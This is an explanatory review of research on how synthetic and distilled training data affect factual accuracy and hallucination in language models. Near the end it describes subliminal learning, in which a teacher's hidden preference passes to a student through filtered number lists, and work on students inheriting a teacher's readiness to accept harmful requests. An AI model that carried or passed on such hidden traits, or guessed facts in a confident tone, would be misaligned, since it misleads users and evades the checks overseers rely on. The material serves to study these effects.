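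A model has more room for error when the text it generates goes further beyond its source. In one method, a model reads a document and discusses how the people, places and ideas in it are related. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that 94.4% of the resulting sentences were factual, excluding matters of opinion, with a 95% interval from 88.9% to 98.6%. At that rate, if errors were independent, a passage of ten such sentences would have a 44% chance of containing at least one error.

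*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) counts errors by document instead. Another model judged 10,000 real documents and 10,000 from each of two generators:

| | Contains a factual error | Same, leaving out documents with no facts to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real documents | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Generator trained at the smaller scale | 15.1% | 23.0% |
| Generator trained at the larger scale | 8.7% | 12.7% |

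More training data made the generator more accurate, but its documents were still nearly five times as likely as real ones to contain an error. The judge that checked for errors was also a language model, and it may have missed plausible-sounding mistakes in both the generated and the real documents.

The K2-Horizon team decided not to check most of its generated text for accuracy. *K2-Horizon* argues that a document is a long series of lessons in predicting the next token. If a solution contains "2+2=5", one lesson is wrong but thousands of others are still useful, so discarding the whole document would waste good text and reduce variety. The team removed only faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless repetition and answers that stop midway.

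This argument works well for arithmetic, because the model will see the right sum in many other places. It works much less well for a stranger's birthday. If the only document that mentions the birthday is replaced by a rewrite with the wrong date, no other text will correct the error. Several independent rewrites could help, because the others might give the right date, but repeating one rewrite ten times would only repeat its error. Even several rewrites wouldn't help if the model that wrote them made the same error in each.

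Microsoft was stricter with Phi-4. Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in source text could badly damage the documents generated from it. They ran generated code to check that it worked, and generated several answers to many questions to find the most common one. But a majority vote can't catch a factual error that the model makes consistently, and people can't read trillions of tokens. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a translation system in which software checks the translated documents and people review only samples.

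### Whether generated text can replace human text

Training on rewritten text is a better substitute for repeating the original text than for training on new human text, because a paraphrase adds no new facts. The 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text in Trinity Large's training data may contain far fewer distinct facts than the same number of tokens from new pages by different people.

Translation can do more, because it makes facts available in a language that has little text of its own. NVIDIA translated English documents into twelve Indic languages. Upstage had 13 trillion tokens of general English text for Solar Open but only 1.1 trillion of Korean, and cites the shortage of good Korean text as a reason for generating more. Translating English pages still can't add local history that nobody wrote down in English.

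Generating textbook-style text suits mathematics and code because a model can combine what it knows to work out answers that no document contains. But if it guesses at an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, the next model trained on the text learns the guess as a fact.

Developers differ on whether they generate text because of a shortage of human writing. Abdin's team values synthetic text because it presents reasoning in small steps that a model can follow, not as a cheap substitute for human writing. *Kimi K2* cites the limited supply of high-quality human text, which supports the newspaper's third link. But Moonshot's response included rewriting that text as well as reinforcement learning, and the rewriting improved factual recall in its own test. Moonshot says that extending the method to more subjects without losing accuracy or adding hallucinations remains a challenge.

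## Fine-tuning on answers written by other models

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, but fine-tuning can change what it does when it doesn't know a fact. Small reasoning models depend heavily on fine-tuning. According to Yao and colleagues, reinforcement learning takes far more computing than fine-tuning, and long chains of thought are extremely hard to write by hand. A developer that already has a large reasoning model can avoid both problems through distillation, which fine-tunes a smaller model (the student) on answers written by the large one (the teacher).

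In Yao's tests, distilled models recalled fewer facts on average than the models they were built from. One possible reason is that the teacher has learned more facts than the student. Suppose the teacher correctly gives the birthday of a minor composer the student has learned nothing about. Fine-tuning trains the student to state that date, even though it has no basis for choosing it over any other. Thousands of such examples could teach it to guess, even if every statement in them is true.

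### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues made an early version of this argument, which they credit to John Schulman and others. At the time, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and Vicuna's developers claimed their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande's team trained its own imitation models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

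The team also tested factual recall on Natural Questions, a set of questions about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31%. These are the scores for two sizes of Meta's LLaMA:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

The models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its accuracy. GPT-4 judged 57% of the original LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the answers from the version with the most fine-tuning. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors.

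The lower scores in the second row are weak evidence that the models had learned to guess. Gudibande and colleagues attribute them to a mismatch between conversational training data and a test with answers of only a few words. The test also required an exact match, so a correct answer inside a paragraph could be marked wrong. The third row shows that training on a teacher's factual answers can even help, probably by training the student to produce facts it had already learned.

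### A controlled test of unfamiliar facts

To find out whether new facts do harm, researchers have to know which facts are new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) worked this out for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They gave the model questions from Wikidata, a public database, each with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.

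The team then built training sets of equal size, with a share of unknown facts that ranged from none to all, and fine-tuned the model on each. All the training answers were correct. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned them all, and its test accuracy had dropped. A simple formula fits the results well:

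test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. After 50 passes, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that the original model had reliably answered. A model trained for as long on well-known facts correctly answered 98.4% of them.

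When the team removed the unknown examples and trained on the rest, long training did little harm, so a shortage of known examples wasn't the cause. The damage also spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming an organisation's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that weren't based on what it knew.

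Replacing the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. After 50 passes over a training set with half its answers unknown, the model trained on the original answers got 39 of every 100 test questions right and 61 wrong. The model trained with the replacements got 34 right and 21 wrong, and declined to answer the rest.

A developer can also avoid most of the harm by stopping training at the peak, so the experiment may overstate what happens in ordinary fine-tuning. It covered one model and very short answers.

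### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know. Its accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only facts it knew well, accuracy ended at about 96%.

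This team doubts that learned guessing is the main cause. They invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, but its accuracy on real facts fell by 39 points after it learned a million name-like places and by at most 4 after it learned a million codes. If practice at stating unknown facts caused the harm, the codes should have done as much damage.

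Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a new fact interferes with old ones stored under similar names. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

This is a kind of forgetting, as the newspaper suggested, but it comes from learning new facts rather than from practising mathematics. Guessing isn't ruled out, because a model might learn to guess only about things with ordinary-looking names, and a string of digits and letters doesn't look like the name of a city.

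In the team's closest test to ordinary distillation, a small Qwen model learned from 15,000 examples in Alpaca, a dataset whose answers came from an OpenAI model. Its accuracy on a set of known facts rose at first, then fell 7.4 points from its peak, ending only 2.6 points below where it started. Penalising the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself reduced the 7.4-point drop to 1.7 points without lowering the quality of its answers.

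Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested longer answers with Qwen3 4B. They split the answers in a crowd-written set of conversations into separate claims, and used five questions per claim to check whether the model could already recall it. They then trained three versions of the model, varying how many of the factual claims in the training answers were familiar. All three versions had the same prompts, and the same 302 examples of declining to answer. These are the results when the team asked for biographies of 500 people:

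| Familiar claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Half | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Learned guessing looks like a better explanation here. The version trained on familiar claims declined far more often, although its training set had no more examples of declining. It made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with roughly 5,700 for the version trained on unfamiliar ones, but it also made a thousand fewer supported claims. Going from half familiar claims to none changed very little, so the harm didn't grow linearly as it had for PaLM. The training answers with only unfamiliar claims were also shorter, and this difference wasn't controlled for.

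Becker's team also tested the versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that its developer released after each training stage. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 30.7% after fine-tuning to 45.7% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 51.8% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

None of these experiments trained a model on a teacher's long chains of thought. They make it plausible that distilled reasoning models learn from their teachers to guess, but mathematics solutions contain few facts like a composer's birthday, so training on such solutions may have a much smaller effect.

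### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait that its training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and threw out any reply that contained anything else. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction, and learned only from the numbers. When the animal was a wolf, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal, compared with 8.9% before training.

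The effect was fragile. It fell to 12.9% when the team removed the standing instruction ("You are Qwen...") that had accompanied the numbers in training. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, and occurred only with some settings of LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains only a small add-on.

These experiments tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so they don't show whether a teacher's factual errors can pass to a student through unrelated data. They also don't cover cases like the R1-Distill models, which started as Qwen or Llama models and learned from a teacher of a different family. *Imprinting* (2026), subtitled "Knowledge Distillation Can Shift Student Behavior", also tests behaviour rather than facts, but it uses more ordinary training data. Its students learn from correct answers to science and mathematics questions, written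 by teachers that differ in how readily they accept harmful requests.

The training text itself is a more obvious route for factual errors. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) warns that a student may inherit its teacher's hallucinations this way. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, suspect that students also pick up a teacher's tendency to guess. But they examined students whose teachers they had deliberately made hard to learn from, so this is weak evidence about ordinary distillation.

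### How good a checker has to be

A developer can keep many errors out of the training data by checking the teacher's answers first, with the same kinds of program that score mathematics and code in reinforcement learning. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good such a checker has to be. For a simple task, sorting items into two groups, they prove that a model trained on enough checked data will become perfectly accurate if:

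e < r/(r + w)

Suppose 70 of every 100 generated answers are wrong. Without a checker, training fails because it works only when fewer than 50% of the generated answers are wrong. A checker that keeps 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones raises that limit to 75%. Training then succeeds because the 27 right answers it keeps outnumber the 21 wrong ones.

A majority is enough here because every example helps the model learn the same rule. Birthdays follow no such rule, so 27 correct ones would not fix 21 false ones.

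Feng's team tested answer-checking on a harder task, computing the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space). Their model got 20.2% of the problems right. When it proposed 50 answers to each problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the answer it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time, so it often failed to pick out a correct answer it had produced.

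A new model trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the model that wrote them. When a perfect checker removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The results imply that the new model would still match the original if the checker let through about half of the wrong answers.

The team had less success without an answer key. They had Llama 2 summarise news articles, then kept those summaries that shared the most words with ones written by professionals. Training on the top eighth by this measure worked better than training on the full set of human summaries. When the stronger Llama 3 picked the summaries without seeing the human ones, the result was about as good as with random selection. Llama 2's own picks did better, perhaps because it picked summaries that were easy to learn from. Shared words are also a poor measure of whether a summary is true.

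### Checking generated facts

Most factual claims have no answer key. Where one exists, such as a verified list of birthdays, it already contains everything a developer would want the model to learn. A mathematics answer key is more useful because a program can use a single number from it to help select pages of working that the key doesn't contain.

Becker and colleagues had their base model write answers, then used GPT-4o mini to keep only the claims that Wikipedia supported. Training on these claims raised the share of supported claims in biographies to 42.3%, compared with 34.0% after training on the model's unchecked answers. A different method raised the share to 56.2% without checking whether claims were true. It kept only the parts of human-written answers that the model could consistently recall, though the trained model then declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies. Checking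 only for truth may be too weak a test, because a model can guess a true claim by luck, and training on lucky guesses encourages more guessing.

The recall method needs ten answers from the model for every claim, plus a stronger model to write the questions and judge the answers. Becker and colleagues see it more as a diagnostic tool than as a method for large datasets.

Using the teacher as the checker takes fewer resources but is unreliable. In one form of distillation, the student writes answers and the teacher's probabilities serve as the score. Zhan and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer outscored a right one to the same question. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, this happened on 35% and 38% of questions in two mathematics sets, and on 50% and 66% in two sets that test specialist knowledge. The rate was only 32% on common-sense questions, so it isn't high on every kind of question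 outside mathematics. The score also accumulates over the length of an answer, which may favour short wrong answers over long right ones.

A biased checker can keep approving the same mistake. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated rounds of training with such checkers and finds that the benefit depends on the checker's bias, its strictness and the amount of data.

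### Better mathematics without better facts

Suppose a teacher model solves a mathematics problem one time in five. If it tries 16 times, there is a 97% chance that at least one attempt is right, and a program can find it. The developer can then fine-tune a student model on a correct solution to a problem that the teacher usually gets wrong. The improved student can attempt harder problems, and the developer can repeat the process.

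If the developer asks the same model 16 times for a birthday it never learned, the model may give 16 different dates. Even if one is correct, the developer can't tell which from the answers alone.

A model could therefore get better at mathematics with every round while its factual knowledge didn't improve, even if the mathematics training did that knowledge no harm. That alone wouldn't explain why a model makes more false claims than before.
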